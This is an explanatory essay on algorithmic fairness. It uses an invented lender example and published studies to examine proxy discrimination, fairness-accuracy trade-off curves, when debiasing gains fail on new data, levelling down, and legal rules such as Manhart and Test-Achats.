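Many debiasing methods try to avoid the legal problem by using the protected attribute only during training. The finished predictor treats people with the same features identically, whatever their group, but to narrow the gap in approvals it has to favour features that are more common in the disadvantaged group.

Lipton and colleagues use invented hiring data to show what this can do. Past employers had hired on work experience alone, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. Women also had longer hair. A method of this kind nearly equalised the hiring rates by giving weight to hair length. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience, whom the past employers would have hired, and accepted several long-haired men whose experience would not have got them the job. Separate cutoffs for men and women would have selected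 the most experienced of each.

Lipton and colleagues repeated the test on about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme, since nobody would knowingly put hair length into a hiring model. Men and women had been admitted at nearly the same rate, so the researchers added bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. When they trained a predictor on these records and then applied the method, 43 applicants lost their places, including five women whose other features resembled men's.

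At the same accuracy, separate cutoffs gave an approval ratio of 0.783, slightly better than the proxy method's 0.776. The proxy method could not raise the ratio any further, but separate cutoffs brought it to nearly 1.0 while losing less than one more percentage point of accuracy. On census data, where the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000, separate cutoffs raised the ratio of women's to men's positive predictions from 0.29 to 0.53 at the same accuracy.

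Lipton and colleagues tested only one proxy method, and a better one might do better. But they also prove that, for any given pair of approval rates, no predictor that ignores the group can be more accurate than the best pair of cutoffs. If the other features reveal the group completely, the predictor can match the cutoffs exactly, but then it is applying group cutoffs indirectly, which they argue should be no less suspect legally. The predictor's scores are also no longer true estimates of anything, so a manager can't tell how much of an applicant's score comes from the forecast and how much from the correction.

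Fryer, Loury and Yuret (2006) studied this kind of disguise in college admissions. A college that wants a diverse class but can't consider race puts less weight on the academic traits that predict performance and more on social traits that stand in for race. Using data on students at several selective colleges, they estimated that, compared with affirmative action that uses race openly, this causes a short-run loss about as large as the loss from ignoring standardised test scores.

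Zhu (2024), in *Machine Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, proposes a way to stop proxy use without setting separate cutoffs. The decision-maker forms its forecasts with full knowledge of group membership, but must then assess every applicant as if they all belonged to the same group. In the postcode example, a predictor trained on both group and postcode would learn that only the group matters. If the lender entered everyone as a member of group A, the predictor would score them all at 0.80, and East would have no advantage over West. Zhu shows that this works even if the decision-maker has mistaken or prejudiced beliefs about the groups, because the same beliefs apply to everyone. But the method removes only the part of a gap that comes from group membership and its stand-ins. The invented lender's scores depend on payment records alone, so assessing everyone as a member of group A would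 not change its 30-point gap.

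## Measuring how much accuracy the removal costs

The invented lender loses 7.5 points of accuracy if it closes its approval gap completely, and half as much if it closes half the gap. A real lender doesn't know its applicants' true repayment rates, so it has to estimate these losses from a limited number of past cases. It needs the trade-off curve, which gives the best accuracy it can reach for each size of remaining gap.

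### Drawing the curve

Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, describe the usual method. Training adjusts a model until its error is as small as possible, and the developer adds a penalty to that error:

training error = prediction error + w × group difference

If w is zero, training ignores the group difference. A larger w trades more accuracy for a smaller difference, so w works like the debiasing strength λ but has no upper limit. The developer trains models at many values of w, then measures each one's accuracy and group difference on people left out of the training data. The developer discards any model that is worse than another on both measures, and the remaining models trace the curve.

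Training this many models takes a long time. In experiments by Taufiq and colleagues, most methods needed 40 models, which took roughly 100 minutes each to train. The researchers instead trained a single model on many values of w, with w as an extra input. This took about 105 minutes, and the resulting curves largely agreed with those from separately trained models.

A curve drawn from one test sample is only an estimate. Taufiq and colleagues scored one model on two different samples of the COMPAS data and got two different curves. Anyone who took them for the curves of two methods would have concluded, wrongly, that one method was better at accuracies between 62% and 66%. They therefore put bands around the curve. The simplest band for a model's accuracy, at 95% confidence and with n people in the test sample, is the measured accuracy plus or minus

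√(ln 40 ÷ 2n)

which is 4.3 points for 1,000 people and 1.4 points for 10,000. This formula is cautious, and other methods give narrower bands. Still, a lender that relied on it and tested 1,000 applicants couldn't be sure that closing half the gap had reduced accuracy at all, because the loss is only 3.75 points.

The band limits how bad the true curve can be more reliably than how good it can be. Apart from sampling error, the true curve can't be worse than any model the lender has trained, because that model's combination of accuracy and gap is attainable. But there may be better models that the lender hasn't trained. Taufiq and colleagues therefore train two extra models in the ordinary way and widen the band if either beats the estimated curve, which is a sensible check but not a guarantee.

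The bands also show how much of a measured loss comes from the debiasing method. Across four datasets, 45% of the results from adversarial debiasing were clearly worse than what was attainable, compared with 3% for another existing method. The curves also differed between datasets, and removing nearly all the group difference was much easier on a collection of online comments than on the COMPAS data.

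### Why the first steps are often cheap

The invented lender's curve is a straight line because every swap adds half a default on average. Real scores usually take many values, so a lender can start by swapping people whose scores are almost the same.

Suppose a lender with 1,000 applicants in each group uses one cutoff for everybody and approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B. Suppose also that scores are spread evenly around the cutoff, with ten people from each group in every percentage point. The lender now raises group A's cutoff by δ and lowers group B's by δ. It refuses 1,000δ more people in group A and accepts 1,000δ more in group B, so the number of loans stays the same and the approval gap shrinks by 2δ. The people it newly refuses score δ/2 above the old cutoff on average, and the people it newly accepts score δ/2 below it. Each swap therefore adds δ defaults on average, and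 the total is

1,000δ × δ = 1,000δ²

Closing the whole 30-point gap requires a δ of 0.15, which means 150 swaps and 22.5 extra defaults. Closing half of it requires a δ of 0.075, which means 75 swaps and 5.6 extra defaults.

| Share of the gap closed | Swaps | Extra defaults, fine-grained scores | Extra defaults, two scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 50 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Half | 75 | 5.6 | 37.5 |
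| Two thirds | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| All | 150 | 22.5 | 75 |

With fine-grained scores, closing the last third of the gap adds 12.5 defaults, five times as many as closing the first third. This result depends on the lender starting from the best single cutoff, where the last person approved in group A and the first person refused in group B are equally good risks. It also depends on how many people score near the cutoff. With twice as many, the lender would move each cutoff only half as far, and closing the whole gap would add about 11 defaults instead of 22.5.

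Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, proves that each further step in removing a group difference reduces a predictor's usefulness by at least as much as the equal-sized step before it. This general rule covers both columns of the table. It holds because a decision-maker who has two predictors can choose between them at random for each person. The results are then a weighted average of the two predictors' results, so every point on the straight line between them is attainable, and the best curve can't fall below that line. Removing half of a group difference therefore never requires giving up more than half as much usefulness as removing all of it. Xu measures usefulness and departures from error-rate balance in units of information, but the same argument works for accuracy and approval gaps, since both average in the same way.

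The rule describes the best attainable curve, so a poor debiasing method can still lose a lot of accuracy in its first step. Even when the rule holds, the first steps can lose a lot of accuracy in absolute terms, as the example of the lender with two scores shows.

### How large the loss is in real data

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) reports almost no loss of accuracy from removing bias in four settings where a programme could help only some of the people who needed it. Johnson County in Kansas could offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of going back to jail. San Jose in California couldn't inspect all 4,500 of its apartment buildings and similar properties every year. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one state most likely to drop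 out. The fourth programme was hypothetical and used public data from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers raise money for their classrooms.

The researchers measured accuracy by precision, the share of the selected cases that had the predicted problem. They measured fairness by recall, the share of the cases with the problem that the programme selected. Recall is one minus the false refusal rate, so equal recall across groups is equal opportunity. Before any correction, recall in Kansas was about 50% higher for white people than for others. In El Salvador, the disparity in recall between students much older than their classmates and other students reached 250%.

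Rodolfa and colleagues then gave each group its own cutoff, chosen on past data to equalise recall, and tested the cutoffs on a later period. The disparities shrank substantially, and precision stayed within one percentage point of that of the uncorrected models. In Kansas they also varied the number of places in the programme and found no loss at any size. Testing on later data makes this good evidence, because a real programme also has to apply past cutoffs to new people. However, the result concerns equal recall, which is easier to reach than equal selection rates when base rates differ.

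In another case, accuracy and fairness improved together. American counties tax homes in proportion to their assessed value, and assessors tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones. Suppose an assessor who knows little about two homes worth $100,000 and $300,000 values both at $200,000. At a tax rate of 1%, each owner pays $2,000, which is 2% of the cheap home's true value and 0.67% of the expensive one's. If the assessor learns each home's size and changes the values to $140,000 and $260,000, both errors shrink, and the owners pay 1.4% and 0.87% of their homes' true values.

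Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, measured changes in accuracy and fairness using 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023. For each of 2,059 counties, they built one model with three facts about each property and another with every available fact. Using every fact instead of three changed both accuracy and fairness significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. In a second test, they added public census data about neighbourhoods to existing assessments in 1,619 counties. Both measures changed significantly in 238 counties and improved in 229 of them.

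These results don't show that debiasing preserves accuracy, because Smith and colleagues improved poor models rather than debiasing them, and a perfectly accurate assessment is also perfectly fair by their measure. Accuracy and fairness can conflict even in this setting. In Cook County, Illinois, owners in the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments at four times the rate of owners in the cheapest fifth. A successful appeal by someone who was overcharged corrects an error, but if mostly rich owners appeal, the tax becomes less fair.

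The results for credit scoring are less encouraging. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) compares eight debiasing methods on seven sets of loan data, with applicants under 25 as the protected group. The table shows, for six of the methods, the average change from an ordinary scoring model. The repair is the rank-by-rank procedure of Feldman and colleagues, and AUC measures how well a model ranks repayers above defaulters.

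| Method | AUC | Profit | Error-rate difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on bias during training | +0.4% | −4.3% | 9.4% smaller |
| Rank-by-rank repair | +0.8% | −10.6% | 4.5% smaller |
| Adversarial debiasing | −0.2% | −13.9% | 3.0% smaller |
| Reweighing the records | −3.2% | −23.0% | 61.2% smaller |
| Changing decisions near the cutoff | −8.6% | −30.7% | 74.6% smaller |
| Flipping decisions at random to balance errors | −16.2% | −59.7% | 11.1% larger |

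AUC is a poor guide to how much profit the lender loses. Adversarial debiasing hardly changed AUC but cut profit by 14%. The small loss of AUC that Alcarva measured may therefore have come with a larger loss of profit.

Among the best results from all the methods combined, reducing the difference in error rates to less than 20 points cost 4.9% of profit on average, while removing it completely cost more than 35%. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) similarly reports that a lender can reduce discrimination while keeping profit relatively high. It also points out that removing a variable changes everyone's score, so a lender that keeps its old cutoff will make a different number of loans. The lender has to reset the cutoff before it can tell how much of the change in profit comes from the debiasing.

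In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) trained models on 25 combinations of database, clinical outcome and protected attribute. Here too, penalising differences between the groups' predictions made the predictions worse within the groups in nearly every case, so the loss did not fall only on the group that had been better off.

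*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), the widest comparison, tested 17 debiasing methods on eight tasks. Performance fell significantly in 53% of cases, while fairness improved significantly in only 46%. Both got worse in 25% of cases. A developer who picks a method without testing it may well reduce performance without improving fairness.

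### What makes the loss small or large

The headline results of these studies conflict less than they seem to, because the studies differ in how scarce the places were, which group difference they removed, and how good the original model was.

The table shows how many more defaults the invented lender has with equal approval rates than with the best unconstrained policy, and how that number changes as money becomes scarcer.

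| Loans available | Extra defaults |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 |
| 1,100 | 25 |
| 1,300 | 75 |
| 1,500 | 25 |
| 1,600 | 0 |

With 1,000 loans, the lender can give 500 to each group, all to people with clean records. With 1,600, it can approve everyone with a clean record in both groups, then equalise the approval rates by choosing among people with missed payments. Between those totals, it runs out of applicants with clean records in group B while still refusing some in group A. It loses the most accuracy at the original 1,300 loans.

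Rodolfa and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results. A programme with few places has a high cutoff, and many people just above and just below it have the problem the programme targets. Small changes to the cutoffs are then enough to equalise recall, and they swap people who are about equally likely to need help. The researchers expected larger accuracy losses where places are less scarce, but they didn't fully test this hypothesis.

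Which group difference is removed matters most when base rates differ. Exact statistical parity then forces even a perfect predictor to make errors, by Zhao and Gordon's bound, while equal recall does not. Rodolfa and colleagues add that equal recall can still substantially reduce accuracy if the data predict the outcome much better for one group than the other, because the programme has to accept many false positives to reach the people it misses.

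The quality of the original model explains the property-tax result. A model well below the curve can become both fairer and more accurate, but once it reaches the curve, it can improve in one respect only by getting worse in the other. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices valued homes with regression models, although research has repeatedly found such models more accurate than the alternatives. *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, by contrast, starts from carefully tuned models of the kinds that lenders and data-science competitors use, which left little room to make them fairer without losing accuracy. Smith and colleagues accept that trade-offs may be more common where assessors already work near the curve.

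### Better data and a wider search

A lender whose model is already as good as its data allow can still improve the curve itself by collecting better data. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, show how to find out which data to collect. They divide each group's error rate into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that remains even for the best possible predictor, because the available facts don't determine the outcome. Bias, in this statistical sense, is the error a model makes because it is too simple to fit a group's pattern. Variance is the error that comes from training on one particular sample instead of another. The difference between two groups' error rates is the sum of the differences in their noise, bias and variance.

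A more flexible model reduces error from bias, more records reduce error from variance, and only new facts about people reduce error from noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if the noise differs between groups, equalising the groups' error rates requires either more information or deliberately worse predictions. Debiasing usually makes predictions worse, and they argue that a developer should consider it only when the model is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure anything more.

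A developer can estimate the effect of adding records by training the model on samples of increasing size and fitting a curve to each group's error rate. Chen and colleagues did this with census data on 32,561 Americans, predicting who earned more than $50,000. The difference between men and women in the rate of missed high earners fell by 40% when the training data grew from 1,000 people to 10,000. The fitted curves suggested that unlimited data would still leave a difference of about 4 percentage points in missed high earners and 8 in false positives, so removing the rest would require new kinds of information about each person.

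They then looked for the people about whom new facts would help most. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. A more detailed breakdown of managerial jobs might therefore narrow the gap. Using the same approach, they found that among cancer patients in intensive care, the error rate for predicted deaths ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups.

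Collecting more information about applicants can also reduce the accuracy lost by closing an approval gap. Suppose the invented lender asks applicants with missed payments for bank statements, and these divide the 500 such people in group B into 200 who repay 70% of the time and 300 who repay 20% of the time. The lender can fill its 150 swaps from the 200 who repay more often. Each swap then adds 0.2 defaults instead of 0.5, so exact parity adds 30 defaults instead of 75. The lender has to pay to collect the statements, and applicants give up some privacy.

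A lender can also search for a better model using the data it has. Models with nearly the same accuracy often make different mistakes, so the gaps between groups vary from model to model. Researchers call this model multiplicity. In American law, a model found this way may count as a less discriminatory alternative. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes vertical search, which tries many settings of one type of model, from horizontal search, which compares different types, such as a regression and a set of decision trees. Samad and colleagues, most of whom work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, recommend horizontal search to lenders with limited resources because it is quick and needs little experimentation. They also report that an earlier project, which debiased mortgage models during training,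 reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13% without losing accuracy.

Searching for a fairer model has limits. Rodolfa and colleagues trained a large set of models for the Kansas programme, and every one had a significant disparity in recall until they changed the cutoffs, so choosing the fairest would not have solved the problem. The invented lender gains nothing from a search either, because a model that sees only one yes-or-no fact can do little except use it or ignore it.

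Searching through many models for the smallest approval gap also makes that gap look smaller than it is. When a lender tests a model on 1,000 applicants per group, the measured gap typically differs from the true one by about 2 points. If the lender tested 40 models, each on a separate sample, and all had a true gap of 30 points, the smallest measured gap would be about 26 points by luck. The lender should therefore test the winning model again on new applicants before claiming an improvement.

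### When the gain disappears on new data

Debiasing has the same problem. A method that equalises two groups' rates in the training data also fits that sample's chance variation, which will differ in a new sample. In the credit study, the method that flipped decisions to balance error rates left those rates further apart on the test data, on average, than the ordinary model did.

In *Debiasing classifiers*, Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020) tested three debiasing methods on nine datasets, splitting each dataset into training and test data in 100 different ways. Changing only the split could turn an improvement in fairness into a deterioration. Accuracy usually fell, sometimes severely. In four of the nine experiments, none of the methods reached full equality on new data. The uncertainty in the fairness measure was usually about ten times that in accuracy, so a test set large enough to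 measure accuracy can be far too small to measure fairness.

Small groups cause much of the uncertainty. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a fairness penalty adds a term to the variance of the measured result, and that this term grows as a group's share of the data shrinks. They confirmed the pattern on 20,000 artificial records. For the invented lender, a test with 1,000 people from each group measures the 30-point gap in approval rates to within about 4 points. With only 100 people from group B, the margin is about 10 points.

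Rodolfa and colleagues had the same difficulty in Kansas when they tried to build a better predictor by combining the best model for each group. Hispanic people made up only about 11% of the data, and the model that looked best for them on past data often did worse on later data. The combined predictor therefore selected too few Hispanic people and left a larger disparity than a single model with adjusted cutoffs. In resampled data, it matched the single model once the Hispanic share exceeded about 20%.

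Agrawal and colleagues suggest partial debiasing as a remedy. One method they tested, reweighing, gives each record a weight so that group and outcome are unrelated in the weighted training data. In the lending example, a defaulter from group A would count as 1.375 people and a defaulter from group B as 0.786. At partial strength, each weight moves a share λ of the way from 1 to its full value, much as in Feldman and colleagues' partial repair, so at λ = 0.5 the two defaulters count as about 1.19 and 0.89. The model then responds less to chance patterns in the sample that produced the weights. Partial debiasing was fairer on new data than full debiasing in 12 of the 27 combinations of dataset and method, so stopping early can produce a fairer predictor, but this result doesn't show that it usually does.

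A simple calculation indicates when to expect it. Suppose the true gap between two groups is g, and a lender's estimate of it has a typical error of σ. The lender shifts its approval rates by a share λ of the estimated gap. On new applicants, the average squared gap that remains is

(1 − λ)²g² + λ²σ²

The first term is the part of the true gap that the lender left alone, and the second is the error it added by correcting for accidents. The sum is smallest when

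λ = g² ÷ (g² + σ²)

If the true gap and the typical error in measuring it are both 5 points, the best λ is 0.5, which typically leaves a gap of about 3.5 points, compared with 5 points under either full removal or none. Partial removal is thus fairer as well as more accurate when the gap is about as small as the measurement error. The invented lender's gap is 30 points and its typical error about 2, so the best λ is above 0.99. If that lender removes only half the gap, it does so to avoid defaults, and group B bears the rest.

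## Deciding whether the limit is absolute or a matter of degree

If the hypothetical lender closes half of its approval gap and stops there to avoid defaults, group B still has a 15-point disadvantage. If a group difference is a wrong that no saving can excuse, the lender must close the whole gap or give up the predictor. If it is a harm that can be larger or smaller, the lender may weigh it against other harms and stop when closing the gap further would do more harm than good.

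The argument for treating the limit as a matter of degree has four premises. The first is that no predictor can be free of every kind of bias at once. The second is that the complaint against a group difference grows with its size. The third is that removing the last part of a bias loses the most accuracy. The fourth is that this loss harms people, often in the group that debiasing should help. The third premise is true of lenders with fine-grained scores, who can start by swapping people with almost the same chance of repaying. It is not true of the invented lender, whose swaps all reduce accuracy by the same amount. The other three premises are more open to dispute.

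### Bias that moves instead of disappearing

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a predictor usually can't be calibrated within groups and also balance its errors between them. The bias that remains could still be negligible, so Elzayn and Goldin calculate how large it is. They assume that the scores are right for the population as a whole, so that 90% of all the people who score 0.9 do repay. It then follows that

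error imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share

Error imbalance is how much higher group A's scores are than group B's among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is how much more often group A repays than group B among people with the same score. Both are weighted sums that give the most weight to outcomes or scores with many people from both groups. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome, counting repayment as 1 and default as 0. The difference in group share is group A's share of the repayers minus its share of the defaulters.

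The invented lender's scores have a mean squared error of 0.1425. Group A makes up 55% of the repayers and 36% of the defaulters, a difference of 0.188, so the two kinds of unfairness add up to 0.0268. The scores are calibrated in both groups, so all of that unfairness is error imbalance.

Elzayn and Goldin extend the equation to yes-or-no decisions. Everyone the lender approves gets one score, the repayment rate of the approved, and everyone it refuses gets another. The table uses these scores to compare four of the lender's policies, with values in thousandths.

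| Policy | Error imbalance | Miscalibration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean records only | 26.8 | 0 | 26.8 |
| Balanced error rates | 0 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| Equal approval rates | −4.8 | 37.5 | 32.7 |
| Random choice | 0 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

The difference in group share is the same under every policy, so the total shrinks only if the lender's predictions improve. Balancing the error rates replaces the error imbalance with miscalibration, since approved applicants now repay 90% of the time in group A and 81% in group B. The decisions also carry less information about who will repay, so the total grows by 18%. Collecting the bank statements described earlier would give the lender better information and reduce the total under the clean-record scores by about a tenth. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements.

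They tested the equation on the COMPAS data. As they gave four kinds of model more facts about each defendant, the models became more accurate, and the total unfairness fell about as much as the equation predicts. They then applied debiasing methods from two widely used software toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and the total unfairness grew.

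Under the equation, the biases can't all be zero unless the predictor is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, but someone can still demand that one particular bias be zero. Approval rates don't appear in the equation, and the equal-approval policy achieves parity exactly, so someone who regards parity as a right can accept a larger total in exchange for it.

The total is also a questionable measure of unfairness. A positive error imbalance disadvantages group B, whose repayers get lower scores, while a positive miscalibration disadvantages group A, whose members have to be better risks to get the same score. Someone who thinks only group B has a complaint could therefore welcome the move from the first column to the second. Under equal approval rates, both numbers reflect a disadvantage for group A, but they partly cancel because their signs differ. Random choice has the largest total,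 although many people would call a lottery the fairest way to share out scarce loans. Elzayn and Goldin call the equation descriptive and leave open which mix of unfairness is ethically right.

The conflict can also disappear when the outcome isn't yes or no. Suppose a lender predicts what share of a debt each borrower will repay, but knows only whether that share will be more than half. Elzayn and Goldin construct a case of this kind in which one group makes up 90% of the people above half and 10% of those below. The scores are both calibrated and balanced, even though the predictions are imperfect and the groups differ.

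### Whether a smaller difference is a smaller wrong

Elzayn and Goldin also defend the second premise. They argue that if it is unfair for people with the same score to face different true risks, it is more unfair when those risks are further apart. They describe miscalibration and error imbalance as scalar properties, which come in degrees, as height does. They cite the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's article "Scalar Properties, Binary Judgments" (2008) for the contrast with binary judgments, such as guilty or not guilty.

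Alexander raises a puzzle that makes the premise less useful than it looks. People usually judge an act to be either forbidden or permitted, but that judgment often depends on something that comes in degrees, such as how much risk the act imposes. So unfairness could come in degrees even though permission does not. Driving at 80 in a 30 zone is worse than driving at 40, but both are illegal. An absolutist can likewise agree that a 30-point gap is worse than a 3-point gap and still forbid both.

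Some philosophers would give up the binary judgment. Alastair Norcross defends scalar consequentialism, which ranks acts from better to worse by their consequences and treats none of them as a duty. McElwee (2022), in *Right and Wrong*, calls this a radical variant of consequentialism because it gives obligation and permission no fundamental place. Lawlor (2009), in *The rejection of scalar consequentialism*, replies that right and wrong can legitimately be derived from properties that come in degrees, and that the line between them need not be arbitrary. Peterson takes an intermediate position, that rightness itself comes in degrees whenever no available act is best in every moral respect. On his view, if total well-being and its equal distribution both matter, neither the clean-record policy nor the equal-approval policy would be entirely right.

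A ranking would be enough for a lender that only wants to choose the best policy, but a regulator needs more because it has to decide whether to penalise the lender.

The premise also fits a group's complaint better than a person's. A 30-point gap means 300 fewer loans for group B than for group A, while a 3-point gap means 30 fewer, so the smaller gap wrongs fewer people. But if a lender turns somebody away because of her race, her complaint is no weaker because the lender did it to few others. The size of a gap is a good measure of harm when a neutral rule affects groups differently, but a poor one when the lender treats individuals differently because of their group.

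### Who bears the loss

Of the 150 people in group B who get loans because of the hypothetical lender's swaps, 90 default. If defaulting leaves a borrower worse off than being refused, the swaps harm more people in group B than they help.

Cooper and Abrams object to describing such results as the "cost of fairness", because the phrase puts the burden of justification on fairness. Researchers could as reasonably speak of the cost of accuracy. Suppose the lender started with equal approval rates and then switched to clean records only. It would prevent 75 defaults by taking 150 loans away from group B, including 60 that the borrowers would have repaid. The numbers are the same in both directions, but now the lender has to justify switching to the more accurate policy.

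The case for limiting how much accuracy to give up is strongest in medicine, where a worse prediction mostly harms the patient. When Pfohl and colleagues penalised differences between groups in clinical models, predictions got worse within nearly every group. The case is weaker in lending, where part of the loss is the lender's profit. Lost profit is a poorer reason than a missed diagnosis for leaving a gap between groups, unless the loss is so large that the bank stops lending.

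### Equality that helps nobody

The lender could reach strict parity more simply than with the swaps by refusing 300 people in group A who have clean records and lending to nobody in their place. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 50%. With enough money, it could instead raise group B's rate to group A's 80%. The table compares the three ways of reaching parity. Net gain is measured in repaid loans, as before, and was 390 under the clean-record policy.

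| | Loans | Approval rate, both groups | Defaults | Accuracy | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse more of group A | 1,000 | 50% | 100 | 67.5% | 300 |
| Swap | 1,300 | 65% | 205 | 72.0% | −135 |
| Approve more of group B | 1,600 | 80% | 310 | 76.5% | −570 |

If a rule required only equal approval rates, a profit-seeking lender would choose the first row. Group B would get the same loans as before, and 270 people in group A who would have repaid would get no loan.

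This is levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, used it against the view that inequality is bad in itself. If it is, its disappearance must be an improvement in at least one respect, however it happens. It would then be in one way better to blind everyone who can see, even though the blind would gain nothing, and many people find that impossible to believe.

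Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, so they would condemn the blinding overall. Parfit gives the example of a society in which everyone is at 150 on some scale of well-being. Most of these egalitarians would rather have half the people at 199 and half at 200, but they would prefer everyone at 150 to half at 101 and half at 200. They would find some cases in between hard to judge, and they have no formula for weighing equality against well-being. But the Levelling Down Objection, as Parfit named it, still applies to them, because the objection is that equality of this kind isn't good in any way. Parfit (2012) repeated that their overall verdict doesn't answer the objection, since a theory can also be wrong about which facts count in favour of an outcome.

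In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) apply the objection to debiasing methods themselves. Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. A developer can lower the cutoff for Black patients, so that more of them get follow-up care, until the false alarms become unacceptable. If a difference remains, the developer can close it by relabelling some white patients from high risk to low risk. This step satisfies equal opportunity, but doctors then miss more cancers among white patients, and no Black patient is better off.

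Developers rarely intend this, but the most accurate way to reach equal rates changes the least certain cases in both groups, as with the lender's cutoffs. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 on census and German credit data, and found that the methods reached parity partly by lowering the rate of the better-off group. They also cite a study of computer vision in which most debiasing methods narrowed the gap by finding fewer true cases in every group. Developers can easily miss such losses because they usually report only the difference between groups, not each group's rate.

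Part of the damage can come from how a settlement defines success. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examines a system that Meta, Facebook's owner, built to comply with a legal settlement over advertising discrimination. The evaluation found that Meta could meet the agreed measures by levelling down, because none of them required the total number of people who saw an advertisement to stay the same. In tests with real advertisements, the system raised advertisers' costs and reduced the number of people who saw advertisements for opportunities.

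Mittelstadt and colleagues use "levelling down" only for losses that don't help the other group. The lender's 150 swaps don't count, because each refusal in group A allows a loan in group B. The levelling-down objection is therefore a reason for the lender not to treat the size of the gap as the only thing that matters, but it is not a reason to stop halfway.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum rate for every group. If every group must have an approval rate of at least 65%, the lender can't comply by lowering group A to 50%. If it has money for only 1,300 loans, it has to make the swaps, but with more money it could leave group A at 80%. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar remedy that keeps equality as a goal but adds a baseline for each group, which also makes levelling down impossible. On the census data, minimum rates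 usually reduced accuracy more than ordinary parity did for the same remaining difference, and someone still has to choose the minimum.

### The egalitarian reply

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin accepts the conclusion that Parfit's readers find absurd, that levelling down makes things better in one respect even when it is a terrible idea overall. He thinks the objection gets its force from an assumption he calls the Slogan, that one situation can't be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for somebody. He rejects the Slogan partly because of what people believe about desert. If wicked people flourished while good people suffered, many would see something bad in the mismatch itself, even if the good people would gain nothing from the downfall of the wicked. Temkin holds that undeserved inequality is unfair in the same way, and that this unfairness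 is bad even if the inequality is worse for nobody.

This reply defends the value of equality but gives little support to strict parity as a rule. Temkin says that equality is one ideal among others and need not be the most important. Someone who shares his view would still have to weigh the fairness gained by refusing 300 good borrowers against the borrowers' loss, which is a question of degree.

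Parfit noted another way out. Some egalitarians think that people who are worse off through no fault of their own have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but don't think inequality is bad in itself. A claim to be raised is no reason to lower others. For group B, it would support the swaps and rule out the first row of the table.

O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that inequality is bad because of its effects on how people live together, such as stigma, servility, domination and the loss of self-respect. On this view, levelling down is worth something only when it improves those relations. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe one case where it did not and one where it did. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them, and the Supreme Court allowed this in 1971. The closure treated Black and white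 residents alike, but it showed Black residents that the city would rather have no public pools than share them. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the state's courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry, and gay and lesbian residents understood this as support.

A developer could level down by withholding an accurate model from everyone until it works for all groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that this can be justified, but point out that when a debiasing method levels down unnoticed, nobody gets the message that the model should work for all groups.

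### Rules that statistics can't override

The strongest absolutist position concerns how an institution treats individuals. Women live longer than men on average, so the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made its female employees contribute 14.84% more than men to get the same monthly pension. Although nobody disputed the statistics, the US Supreme Court ruled in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978) that the higher contributions violated the Civil Rights Act of 1964, because the Act protects individuals and many women don't live as long as the average man. Those women took home less pay than their male colleagues and never received the longer pension they were paying for. The Court held that a true generalisation about a group does not justify burdening a member it doesn't fit, and that the Act contains no exception for employers who can show that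 women cost more.

The reasoning behind such a rule is that a right protects people only if it holds even when breaking it would be efficient. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps, which beat any card of another suit. If an accurate enough forecast could justify unequal treatment, people would also have the least protection where past discrimination had done the most damage, for instance by keeping a group's pay low and so making its members worse credit risks.

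But every predictor applies generalisations to individuals. The clean-record policy refuses 280 people with missed payments who would have repaid, and each of them could say that the generalisation doesn't fit them. If *Manhart* covered all generalisations, no lender could use any data. The rule has to rest on something special about sex and race, such as the history of their use or the fact that people don't choose them. It therefore forbids the use of particular attributes, not the existence of group differences. The Court observed in a footnote that any neutral practice will affect some group more than another, and that this alone doesn't show discrimination.

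The rule can even forbid removing all the bias, since the swaps mean refusing 150 people in group A because of their group. So an absolute rule about individual treatment and an absolute rule about equal approval rates would give the lender opposite instructions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result in *Test-Achats* (2011). A 2004 directive required insurers to ignore sex when setting premiums and benefits, but let member states make an exception where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Court struck down the exception with effect from 21 December 2012 because states could keep it indefinitely, which worked against the directive's goal of equal treatment.

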